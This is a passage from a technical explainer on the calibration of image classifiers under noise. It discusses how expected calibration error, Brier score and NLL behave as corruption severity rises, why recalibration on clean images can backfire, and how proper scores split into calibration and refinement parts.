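| 5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | +0.21 | 0.48 | +0.08 |

Suppose that at each severity the bins are either all overconfident or all underconfident, so that ECE equals the size of the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Network A's ECE then rises from 0.03 to 0.21, while network B's falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and then rises to 0.08. Network B has a lower ECE at severity 5 than on clean images, although its accuracy has dropped from 85% to 40%.

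The turning point follows from the earlier formula for the gap on noisy images. With $g_0$ for the gap on clean images, $L$ for the loss of accuracy and $r$ for the confidence lost per point of accuracy, it becomes

$$g = g_0 + (1 - r)L.$$

If $g_0$ is negative and $r$ is below 1, the gap reaches zero at

$$L^* = \frac{-g_0}{1 - r}.$$

For network B, this loss is 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.60, between severities 3 and 4. The gap returns to its original size only when the loss doubles to 0.50, at an accuracy of 0.35. A benchmark that stops at severity 5, where accuracy is still 0.40, would never show network B with a higher ECE than it has on clean images.

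In practice, ECE rarely reaches zero at the turning point, because some bins are already overconfident there while others are still underconfident.

The same reasoning applies within a single bin. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) consider changes that affect which images turn up, but not the probability that a given image belongs to each class. They prove that calibration then stays the same if and only if, among images with the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class stays the same. In their two-class example, the classifier assigns the first class a probability of 0.75 for two different inputs, and the true probability is 0.5 for both. The error at that confidence level therefore stays at 0.25 however much the mix of the two inputs changes.

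Noise usually breaks this condition, because noisy images that get a confidence of 0.8 tend to be harder to classify than clean images that get the same confidence. But this can improve calibration. Suppose a network is right on 90% of the clean images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and on 80% of the noisy ones. The condition fails, but at that confidence the network is underconfident on clean images and perfectly calibrated on noisy ones.

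### The 2021 comparison of model families

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues asked whether newer networks were as badly calibrated as those Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. They released calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families. Their ImageNet-C results pool all 15 corruption types.

ECE generally rose with severity, as Ovadia and colleagues had also found. It rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, than for the convolutional families. Within most families, the larger networks had slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones on clean images but lower ECE under strong corruption. This reversal was clearest after temperature scaling.

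The amount of pretraining did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the 50-layer versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 on clean images. The researchers took this as a hint that architecture matters more. Because the comparison used clean images, it doesn't show how pretraining affects calibration under noise.

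ECE fell as corruption got stronger in only one family, a set of convolutional networks called EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. To find out why, Minderer and colleagues worked out the temperature that would best correct each network at each severity. A temperature above 1 means the network is overconfident, and one below 1 means it is underconfident. Most families started slightly above 1 on clean images and climbed from there, while EfficientNet-NoisyStudent started below 1. When the researchers corrected every network with a temperature fitted on clean images, ECE rose with severity in all the families, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

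EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was also the only family in the comparison whose developers had used label smoothing. This technique changes the targets that a network learns to reproduce. Instead of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the target for class $k$ is

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1 - \lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is the ordinary label, $K$ the number of classes and $\lambda$ the amount of smoothing. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001. A network that matches its targets exactly will give a confidence of about 0.90 even to images that it always classifies correctly.

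Minderer and colleagues tested this explanation by training copies of one network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of smoothing. Before any correction, copies with some smoothing had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the copy without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had lowered the network's starting confidence without making it follow accuracy more closely. Such an underconfident network is in effect tuned to a particular strength of corruption, and it has a higher ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images.

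### Later networks whose ECE falls

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that calibration error fell as corruption increased in three widely used networks from 2022 and 2023: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. They compared these with three older designs. The tests used all 19 corruption types in ImageNet-C, and the published ECE curves average over them, so these results do not isolate the effect of noise either.

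On clean images, the more accurate networks had higher calibration error. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the older vision transformer, ViT, had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the three newer networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy.

As the corruption got stronger, all six networks became less accurate, but their ECEs moved in different directions.

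| Network | Design | Pretraining | ECE as severity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None beyond ImageNet | Rises |
| Swin-S3-B | Transformer | None beyond ImageNet | Rises |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21k | Rises |
| BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, filling in hidden patches | Falls |
| EVA-S/14 | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, filling in hidden patches | Falls |
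| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k | Falls |

ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for the same larger collection, of which the usual 1,000 classes are a part.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to the networks' initial underconfidence, which corruption offsets by raising confidence relative to accuracy. Their reliability diagrams fit this explanation. Under corruption, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer ones became nearly calibrated or slightly overconfident. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption.

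But the starting gap can't explain everything. A network whose confidence begins 0.094 below its accuracy, and which is still underconfident after losing 0.30 of accuracy, must have lost more than 0.206 of confidence. That is at least 0.69 points of confidence per point of accuracy, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. Hekler and colleagues also observed that newer networks shifted less towards overconfidence than older ones. The newer networks seem to have two advantages under corruption. Their confidence starts lower relative to their accuracy, and it follows accuracy more closely. The second advantage is more valuable, because recalibration can quickly produce or remove a low starting confidence.

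The same pattern appeared without synthetic damage on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Compared with the original images, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hekler and colleagues present their 2025 results as contradicting the 2021 study. In that study, the newer families were more accurate and better calibrated than the older ones, and ECE rose with corruption in nearly all of them. Hekler and colleagues found that the more accurate networks were worse calibrated on clean images, and that their ECE fell with corruption.

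Much of the disagreement disappears after temperature scaling on clean images, which removes most of the initial underconfidence or overconfidence. In the 2021 study, ECE then rose with severity in every family. In the 2025 study, the recalibrated networks also did well on clean and mildly corrupted images and much worse on severely corrupted ones. The two groups mainly tested networks that differed in their initial calibration on clean images, which probably matters more than the differences in method. One group used 100 bins and 15 corruptions and the other used 15 bins and 19 corruptions, but Hekler and colleagues found the same results on clean images with 25 and 50 bins.

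It is harder to explain why ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA start out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and training methods such as data augmentation as possible causes, but did not run the experiments that would separate them. The networks they chose still make some simple explanations unlikely. The broad type of architecture does not divide the two groups, because ViT and BEiT are both transformers with the same model size and patch size, yet their ECEs move in opposite directions, and ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, behaves like BEiT. Large-scale pretraining doesn't divide them either, since ViT had it and still showed the older pattern. Learning to fill in hidden patches cannot be the common cause, because ConvNeXt was not trained that way.

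The most likely remaining explanation is the details of the training recipe. Newer recipes rely heavily on label smoothing and on augmentations that blend two photographs and their labels. Both methods train a network to spread its probability over several classes. This explanation is an inference by elimination, because there are only six networks and they differ in many ways at once. The experiment with EfficientNet-B4 supports it more directly, because only the amount of label smoothing varied.

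Results on medical images also suggest that the difference comes from training. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. They then applied 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, blur and field-specific damage such as black corners. Calibration error on these images followed the older pattern, rising with classification error in all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

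The architectures had not changed, so architecture alone cannot produce a falling ECE. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall to extensive pretraining on images similar to the test images. But the fine-tuned networks had also started from pretrained weights, which suggests that the final stage of training strongly influences the starting gap. A network fine-tuned for a new task may therefore not keep the calibration pattern that researchers measured on ImageNet. On the skin images, ConvNeXt still had higher accuracy and a lower ECE under corruption than the other three networks.

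### How recalibration on clean images can backfire

For an overconfident network, the temperature fitted on clean images is above 1, which lowers confidence. Confidence also needs to be lowered under noise, so the correction normally helps, though often too little. It helped too little for the vision transformer that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, but noise was only part of the reason, because the same correction had barely worked on clean images, leaving an ECE of 9.4%.

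For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence. This improves calibration on clean images but removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of noise. The next table shows network B after such a correction. For simplicity, each correction in the table raises mean confidence by the same amount at every severity, although a real temperature changes some confidences more than others. The last column is for a correction fitted on an equal mixture of all six severities.

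| Severity | Gap without correction | Gap after fitting on clean images | Gap after fitting on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 4 | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| Average size | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.053 |

The clean-image correction improves calibration at severities 0 to 2 and worsens it from severity 3 onwards. It stops helping once noise has closed half of the original gap. Network B reaches that point after losing 0.125 in accuracy, when its gap is −0.05 without the correction and +0.05 with it.

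Hekler and colleagues found the same sequence in real networks. On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Under mild corruption (severities 1 and 2), recalibration still helped the newer networks. But temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Three recalibration methods more flexible than temperature scaling also raised it at those severities, so the increase is due more to fitting on clean images than to the simplicity of temperature scaling.

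*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that the best correction to a network's confidence depends on how hard the images are. Corrupted test images are usually harder than the images used to fit the correction, so a correction that is optimal for the fitting images is wrong for the corrupted ones. If the network was overconfident on the fitting images, the correction lowers its confidence too little, and if it was underconfident, the correction may raise its confidence when it should lower it.

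Two studies from 2026 report similar failures with other kinds of image change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models for satellite images by adding artificial cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left one model's ECE under heavy cloud almost unchanged (0.400 without scaling, 0.403 with it). A different type of final classifier, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

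Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. The networks were underconfident on X-rays from the first system, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays from the second system, these temperatures raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. ECE rose slightly in two combinations, fell slightly in one and stayed at 0.181 in the fourth.

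Confidence had to increase because each disease had only two possible answers, present or absent, and in that case any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The more informative result is that the networks became more confident in their mistakes without becoming better calibrated overall. One weakness of this evidence is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperatures on only 202 images.

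### Recalibration on perturbed images

If clean images give the wrong temperature for noisy ones, one remedy is to add noise to the images used for fitting. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues did this with Gaussian noise in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021). For each dataset, they chose ten noise levels so that the network's accuracy fell in equal steps to the level of random guessing. They added noise at a randomly chosen level to each held-out image, then fitted the usual recalibration methods on these images without changing the network.

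They tested seven ImageNet networks on the perturbations of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which include noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The table gives the mean ECE over these perturbations. Its last column covers isotonic regression, which corrects the original probabilities with a flexible rising curve instead of a single temperature.

| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, perturbed images | Isotonic regression, perturbed images |
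|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.046 |

A temperature fitted on clean images lowered the ECE of five networks and more than halved it for four of them. It raised the ECE of EfficientNet-B7 from 0.092 to 0.135 and more than doubled that of MobileNetV2, as one would expect of networks that start out underconfident. These results predate those of Hekler and colleagues by four years, so the problem is not limited to the newest designs.

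Fitting the temperature on perturbed images gave a lower ECE than fitting it on clean ones for five of the seven networks. It made almost no difference for ResNet-50 and raised the ECE of VGG19 from 0.045 to 0.093. For VGG19 and MobileNetV2, leaving the probabilities unscaled would have been better than using this temperature. A likely reason is that the strongest noise levels reduce accuracy to chance, while many of the test perturbations are milder, so the fitted temperature is too high for the milder ones.

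The improvement does not extend to clean images, where Tomani and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on perturbed images left about as much calibration error as no correction. In the invented network, no single temperature suits both clean and noisy images. Fitting on the mixture gives the smallest average gap of the three options, 0.053, but leaves the network underconfident on clean images and overconfident at severity 5. Isotonic regression fitted on perturbed images also kept calibration error low on clean images. It can correct high and low confidences by different amounts, and noisy images tend to have lower confidences than clean ones. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which class ranks first, although the effect on accuracy was minor.

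Pooling also makes these figures look better than the calibration at any one noise level. For each perturbation, Tomani and colleagues combined the images from all strengths before computing ECE, so underconfident predictions on mild images can cancel overconfident ones on badly damaged images in the same bin. For network B, the gaps after fitting on the mixture sum to zero (before rounding), so its pooled ECE could be very low even though its gap at severity 5 is still 0.11. A user whose camera always produces the same amount of noise would face the gap at that severity, and could reduce it by fitting the temperature on images with that much noise.

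### Lower confidence by design

A network can also be made somewhat underconfident from the start. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 420 models and eight classification tasks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. Their test images differed from the training images in natural ways, such as a new scanner, a different staining method for tissue samples or a new location for wildlife cameras, rather than through added noise. They chose such changes because results on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to real ones. Results on real changes may not always carry over to synthetic corruptions either.

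Among networks trained from random weights and left uncorrected, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE on the changed images in seven of the eight tasks. In two of those seven, their ECE was about half that of standard training. Entropy regularisation penalises the network during training for concentrating its probability on few classes. Neither method was as consistent alone. The gain often came with worse calibration on images like those used in training, as the starting-gap explanation predicts for a network that is less confident everywhere.

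After recalibration, none of the special training methods consistently beat standard training. This is consistent with the EfficientNet-B4 experiment, where label smoothing's benefit disappeared after temperature scaling.

The most consistent recalibration method for single networks was temperature scaling with some unrelated images mixed into the held-out set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes, and found that about one for every ten ordinary images worked well. This lowered calibration error on the changed images even in medical tasks, where the textures looked nothing like the scans. The unrelated images presumably raise the fitted temperature, because no confident answer on them can be right. Unlike the approach of Tomani and colleagues, this method does not require guessing how the images will be damaged, but it often had the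 same drawback of raising calibration error on ordinary images.

When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks, the texture images no longer helped and often made calibration worse, on both ordinary and changed images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave the best calibration on the changed images.

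## How can ECE improve while accuracy, Brier score and NLL get worse?

An underconfident network can have a lower ECE on noisy images than on clean ones. Its Brier score and NLL usually still get worse, because they also depend on how informative the predictions are about the true class. Noise removes much of that information, and ECE does not measure how much is lost.

### Splitting a score at one confidence level

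Take a network that gives every image the same confidence $c$ and is right on a share $a$ of them. A top-label score considers only whether the first-ranked class is correct, which makes the algebra simple. The top-label Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It runs from 0 to 1. Each right answer costs $(1-c)^2$ and each wrong one costs $c^2$, so the average is

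$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = c^2 - 2ac + a = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The last step adds and subtracts $a^2$. The calibration term, $(c-a)^2$, is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The refinement term, $a(1-a)$, does not contain $c$, so adjusting the confidence cannot reduce it.

The top-label log loss splits in the same way:

$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c) = \underbrace{a\ln\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}}_{\text{calibration}}\;\underbrace{-\,a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

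The calibration part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stated probability is from the actual one. It is zero when $c=a$ and positive otherwise. The refinement part is an entropy, which is the loss that remains when $c=a$.

With a single confidence level, ECE is $|c-a|$, so it measures only the calibration part, not the refinement part. The table illustrates this with clean-image figures close to those of ConvNeXt on ImageNet and invented noisy-image figures.

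| Measure | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy $a$ | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Confidence $c$ | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.1285 | 0.2504 |
| – calibration part | 0.0081 | 0.0004 |
| – refinement part | 0.1204 | 0.2500 |
| Top-label log loss | 0.431 | 0.694 |
| – calibration part | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| – refinement part | 0.405 | 0.693 |

ECE falls by more than three-quarters while the top-label Brier score nearly doubles. Better calibration saves 0.0077, but the loss of accuracy adds 0.1296.

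The saving is small because the Brier score squares the gap, so a gap of 0.09 costs only 0.0081 to begin with. When accuracy falls from $a_0$ to $a_1$, the refinement part changes by

$$(a_0-a_1)(a_0+a_1-1).$$

If accuracy starts at 0.86, a fall of 1.1 percentage points adds 0.0081 to the top-label Brier score, as much as miscalibration originally contributed. Any larger fall that leaves accuracy at or above 50% raises the score even if the network becomes perfectly calibrated. For the log loss, the corresponding fall is about 1.5 points.

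### From top-label scores to all classes

Top-label scores can improve when accuracy becomes very low. The product $a(1-a)$ is largest at 0.5 and shrinks as $a$ falls below that. A network that is right on 5% of badly damaged images, with a confidence of 0.05, has a top-label Brier score of 0.0475, which is better than the 0.1285 on clean images in the example. The network is nearly useless as a classifier, but it scores well because it gives low confidence to answers that are mostly wrong.

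The full Brier score and NLL, which use the probability of the true class, do not reward such a network. Suppose its predictions are calibrated for every class, so that the predicted probabilities $p_k$ match how often each class occurs among the images that receive them. The expected Brier score on those images is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

No $p_k$ is larger than the confidence, so the sum of squares cannot exceed the confidence either. A calibrated network's mean confidence equals its accuracy, which gives

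$$\text{Brier} \ge 1-\text{accuracy}.$$

Similar reasoning gives $\text{NLL} \ge -\ln(\text{accuracy})$ for a calibrated network. At 50% accuracy, its Brier score cannot be below 0.5 and its NLL cannot be below 0.69. At 5% accuracy, the limits are 0.95 and 3.00. So as accuracy falls, the best Brier score and NLL that a calibrated network can achieve get worse.

The full scores also get worse in the clean-to-noisy example. If the network spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, the full Brier score rises from 0.27 to 0.75 and NLL from 1.40 to 4.15.

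### The general split into calibration and refinement

Real networks produce many different lists of probabilities. The derivation still works if one groups the images that receive the same list $p$ and writes $q$ for the actual class frequencies within a group. Let $S(p,q)$ be the average score in the group. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define two quantities for any scoring rule:

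$$H(q) = S(q,q), \qquad d(p,q) = S(p,q) - H(q).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the score of a forecaster who reports the true frequencies. The divergence $d(p,q)$ is the penalty for reporting $p$ instead. Adding them gives the group's score, and averaging over all groups gives

$$\text{mean score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,q)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

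For a strictly proper rule, the divergence is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. For the Brier score, the divergence is $\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ and the entropy is $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. For NLL, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the entropy is the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$.

This result came from weather forecasting. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) trace such splits to Murphy (1973). Ovadia and colleagues credit DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with dividing the Brier score into calibration and refinement, and Bröcker (2009) with extending the division to every proper scoring rule.

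The refinement part can be split once more. With $\bar q$ for the class frequencies in the whole test set,

$$\mathbb{E}[H(q)] = \underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\bar q,q)]}_{\text{discrimination}}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who knows how common each class is but never looks at an image. Discrimination is how much the network's predictions would improve on that score after perfect recalibration. On ImageNet, where the classes are equally common, uncertainty equals the score of a uniform guess (0.999 for Brier and 6.91 for NLL). Noise does not change the labels, so both values stay the same at every severity. If the full Brier score gets worse while its calibration part improves, the network's discrimination must have declined.

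ECE resembles the calibration part, but Ovadia and colleagues point out that it is not the calibration term of any proper scoring rule. When each bin contains a single confidence level, ECE still sets limits on the calibration part of the top-label Brier score:

$$\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{calibration part of the top-label Brier score} \;\le\; \text{ECE}.$$

For a given ECE, the calibration part of the top-label Brier score is smallest when the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same size in every bin, where it equals the square of the ECE. An ECE of 0.10 can account for as little as 0.01 of the Brier score, so a large relative improvement in ECE can barely change the total.

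### Perfect calibration without information

A classifier that always reports the class frequencies is the limiting case. Suppose 70% of the test images show cats and 30% show dogs, and the classifier gives every image a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. It always answers "cat" and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its discrimination is zero too, and its full Brier score is 0.42, the same as the uncertainty. The uniform guess described earlier is another example.

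Trained networks can come close to this limit. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained small networks on artificial data with ten classes. The largest class had 30 times as many training examples as the smallest, but the test set was roughly balanced. One network used the standard cross-entropy loss, and another used logit adjustment, which corrects for how common each class was in training.

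| Training method | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.164 | 0.042 | 0.898 | 2.295 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.629 | 0.051 | 0.517 | 1.128 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the ten classes. The cross-entropy network has the lower ECE, although its Brier score and NLL are almost the same as those of a uniform guess (0.900 and 2.303). The difference in ECE is too small to matter, given only five training runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.012 for each ECE. The two ECEs are close even though one network is nearly uninformative and the other is right on almost two-thirds of the examples. The data were not noisy images, but if noise made a network's predictions nearly uniform, its ECE would be just as low.

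### Conflicts between methods in the 2019 benchmark

The measures can disagree about which of several methods is best, as well as about whether noise has made one network worse. Besides the plain ResNet-50 and temperature scaling fitted on clean images, Ovadia and colleagues tested four other methods on ImageNet:

- The ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks.
- Dropout keeps switching off random units at test time and averages 128 predictions.
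- Last-layer dropout does so only just before the final layer.
- Last-layer SVI (stochastic variational inference) learns a probability distribution for each weight in the final layer, instead of a single value.

The table gives the median results of all six over the 80 corrupted test sets described earlier, which include other corruptions as well as noise.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
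| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.667 | 2.446 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.754 | 3.046 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.071 | 0.723 | 2.858 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.106 | 0.766 | 3.504 |

Dropout has less than half the plain network's ECE and ranks second of the six, but it ranks fifth on both Brier score and NLL, behind the plain network. Dropout probably brought confidence closer to accuracy on average but made the predictions less informative, though this can't be proved from separate medians for each measure.

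Last-layer SVI shows a similar conflict at the upper quartile, where the damage is worse. Its ECE is lower than the plain network's (0.148 against 0.164), but its Brier score (0.938 against 0.914) and NLL (5.199 against 4.305) are higher. The ensemble has the best median on all three measures, so good calibration does not require worse refinement.

The benchmark paper concludes that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. Its ImageNet medians support this for ECE but not for the Brier score or NLL. On CIFAR-10, dropout did better than temperature scaling on all three metrics. The metrics disagreed in the opposite direction for last-layer dropout on CIFAR-10, where its median ECE was slightly worse than the plain network's (0.136 against 0.127), but its Brier score (0.416 against 0.425) and NLL (1.086 against 1.120) were slightly better.

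Temperature scaling can lower ECE substantially while barely changing the Brier score or NLL. Scaling by a known temperature is reversible, so two images have the same predicted probabilities after scaling only if they did before. The refinement part of each score therefore stays the same, and on any one test set, the whole change in the Brier score or NLL comes from calibration. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE by about 30%, but the median Brier score by only 1% and NLL by less than 3%. The ensemble lowered the median Brier score by about nine times as much as temperature scaling did, so most of its advantage probably comes from refinement.

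In other problems, worse calibration can account for much more of the rise in the Brier score. It caused most of the rise when Ovadia and colleagues predicted clicks on online advertisements and randomly replaced some of the input values.

### What accuracy misses

Accuracy can conflict with the proper scores too. Ovadia and colleagues trained versions of LeNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on digits rotated or shifted sideways by increasing amounts. These changes damage accuracy much as noise does. The version that used SVI throughout the network was the least accurate on the unaltered test digits, but it had the best Brier score by a clear margin on strongly rotated or shifted ones.

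Accuracy fell for every method as the shift increased, with little visible difference between methods. The Brier scores differed more because the methods differed in confidence. The SVI network was generally less confident, but its high-confidence answers were right more often than those of the other networks, and it made far fewer confident mistakes. Someone choosing a network by its accuracy on clean digits would have rejected it.

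SVI's advantage on MNIST did not carry over to larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues found SVI difficult to get working on ImageNet, so they used only the last-layer version there. It had the worst median Brier score and NLL of the six methods. The MNIST result shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure, but it is not evidence that SVI protects large networks from noise.

Accuracy and ECE together do not determine a proper score. Suppose two networks are each right on half of a set of noisy images. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. The second gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and is right on 90% and 10% of them respectively. Both have an accuracy of 0.5 and an ECE of zero, but the first has a top-label Brier score of 0.25 and a top-label log loss of 0.69, while the second has 0.09 and 0.33. A user of the second network could accept the confident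 answers and check the rest, but a user of the first would not know which answers to check first.

### How much of the rise comes from lost accuracy?

The proper scores depend partly on accuracy, so a higher Brier score under noise may add little information beyond accuracy itself. Researchers can try to remove the effect of accuracy by comparing networks or by examining one network at a time.

*Regression residuals.* Minderer and colleagues took the first approach in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that Brier score, NLL and classification error were highly correlated across networks, so they fitted a straight line that predicts a network's score from its error:

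$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the classification error of network $i$, $y_i$ is its Brier score or NLL, and $r_i$ is the residual. A negative residual means the network's score is better than expected for its accuracy. For example, if the line were $0.03 + 1.25x$, a network with an error of 0.20 would have a predicted Brier score of 0.28, so an actual score of 0.27 would give a residual of −0.01.

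After temperature scaling, the networks' Brier scores on clean ImageNet photographs ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, while the residuals were only about 0.01 in either direction. Accuracy therefore explained nearly all the differences in Brier score between networks. The residuals still separated the model families and placed them in largely the same relative positions as ECE did.

This method is less suited to measuring the damage from noise. Minderer and colleagues applied it to clean photographs and three sets of natural or artistic images, but not to ImageNet-C. They fitted a new line for each set, so the residuals average zero within each set. If noise harmed the probabilities of all the networks equally, the line would shift to match, and the residuals would not show the damage.

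Fitting the line on clean images and extending it to noisy ones creates another problem, because the true relation is curved. Suppose a network is calibrated, gives every answer the same confidence and spreads the remaining probability evenly over many classes. With an error of $x$, its Brier score is about $2x-x^2$. A line through the points for errors of 0.1 and 0.3 predicts a score of 1.47 at an error of 0.9, but the actual score is 0.99, which leaves a residual of −0.48. That would look like a large improvement in calibration, although the network was perfectly calibrated throughout.

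*Recalibration on labelled noisy images.* The other approach measures the calibration part directly. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe it for forecasts with two outcomes, such as whether an answer is right or wrong. They recalibrate the forecasts with an isotonic regression curve fitted to the test data itself, then compute the score again. With $\bar S$ for the original mean score, $\bar S_C$ for the score after recalibration and $\bar S_R$ for the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency,

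$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S-\bar S_C)}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_R-\bar S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

They applied this to forecasts of solar flares one day ahead, for which the uncertainty was 0.211. A Korean forecast was better calibrated than a Belgian one, with a calibration part of 0.007 against 0.014. But its Brier score was worse, 0.184 against 0.172, because its discrimination was lower, 0.035 against 0.053.

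For an image classifier, the same calculation at each noise severity would show how much of the change in the top-label Brier score comes from lost accuracy. The constant forecast is then the accuracy $a$, so the uncertainty is $a(1-a)$, and its change from clean to noisy images is the part due to accuracy alone. The change in discrimination shows whether confidence has become better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, both networks have 50% accuracy and therefore an uncertainty of 0.25, but discrimination is 0 for the network with constant confidence and 0.16 for the other.

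The calculation needs correct labels for the noisy images, so it can be used to diagnose the damage but not to correct predictions on unlabelled images. Fitting and scoring the curve on the same images also makes the calibration part slightly too large, because the curve fits chance variations in those images. This effect should be small with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

### Errors that cancel among images with the same confidence

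Recalibration treats all answers with the same confidence alike, although some may be much more reliable than others. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.6 to equal numbers of test images with mild and severe noise, and is right on 80% of the mild ones and 40% of the severe ones. Its overall accuracy on these images is 60%, which matches its confidence, so their bin adds nothing to ECE even though the network is underconfident on the mild images and overconfident on the severe ones.

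Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, study this hidden error under the name grouping loss. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probabilities, $C$ the average true probabilities among images with the same $p$, and $Q$ the true probabilities for the individual image. They divide the mean score into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

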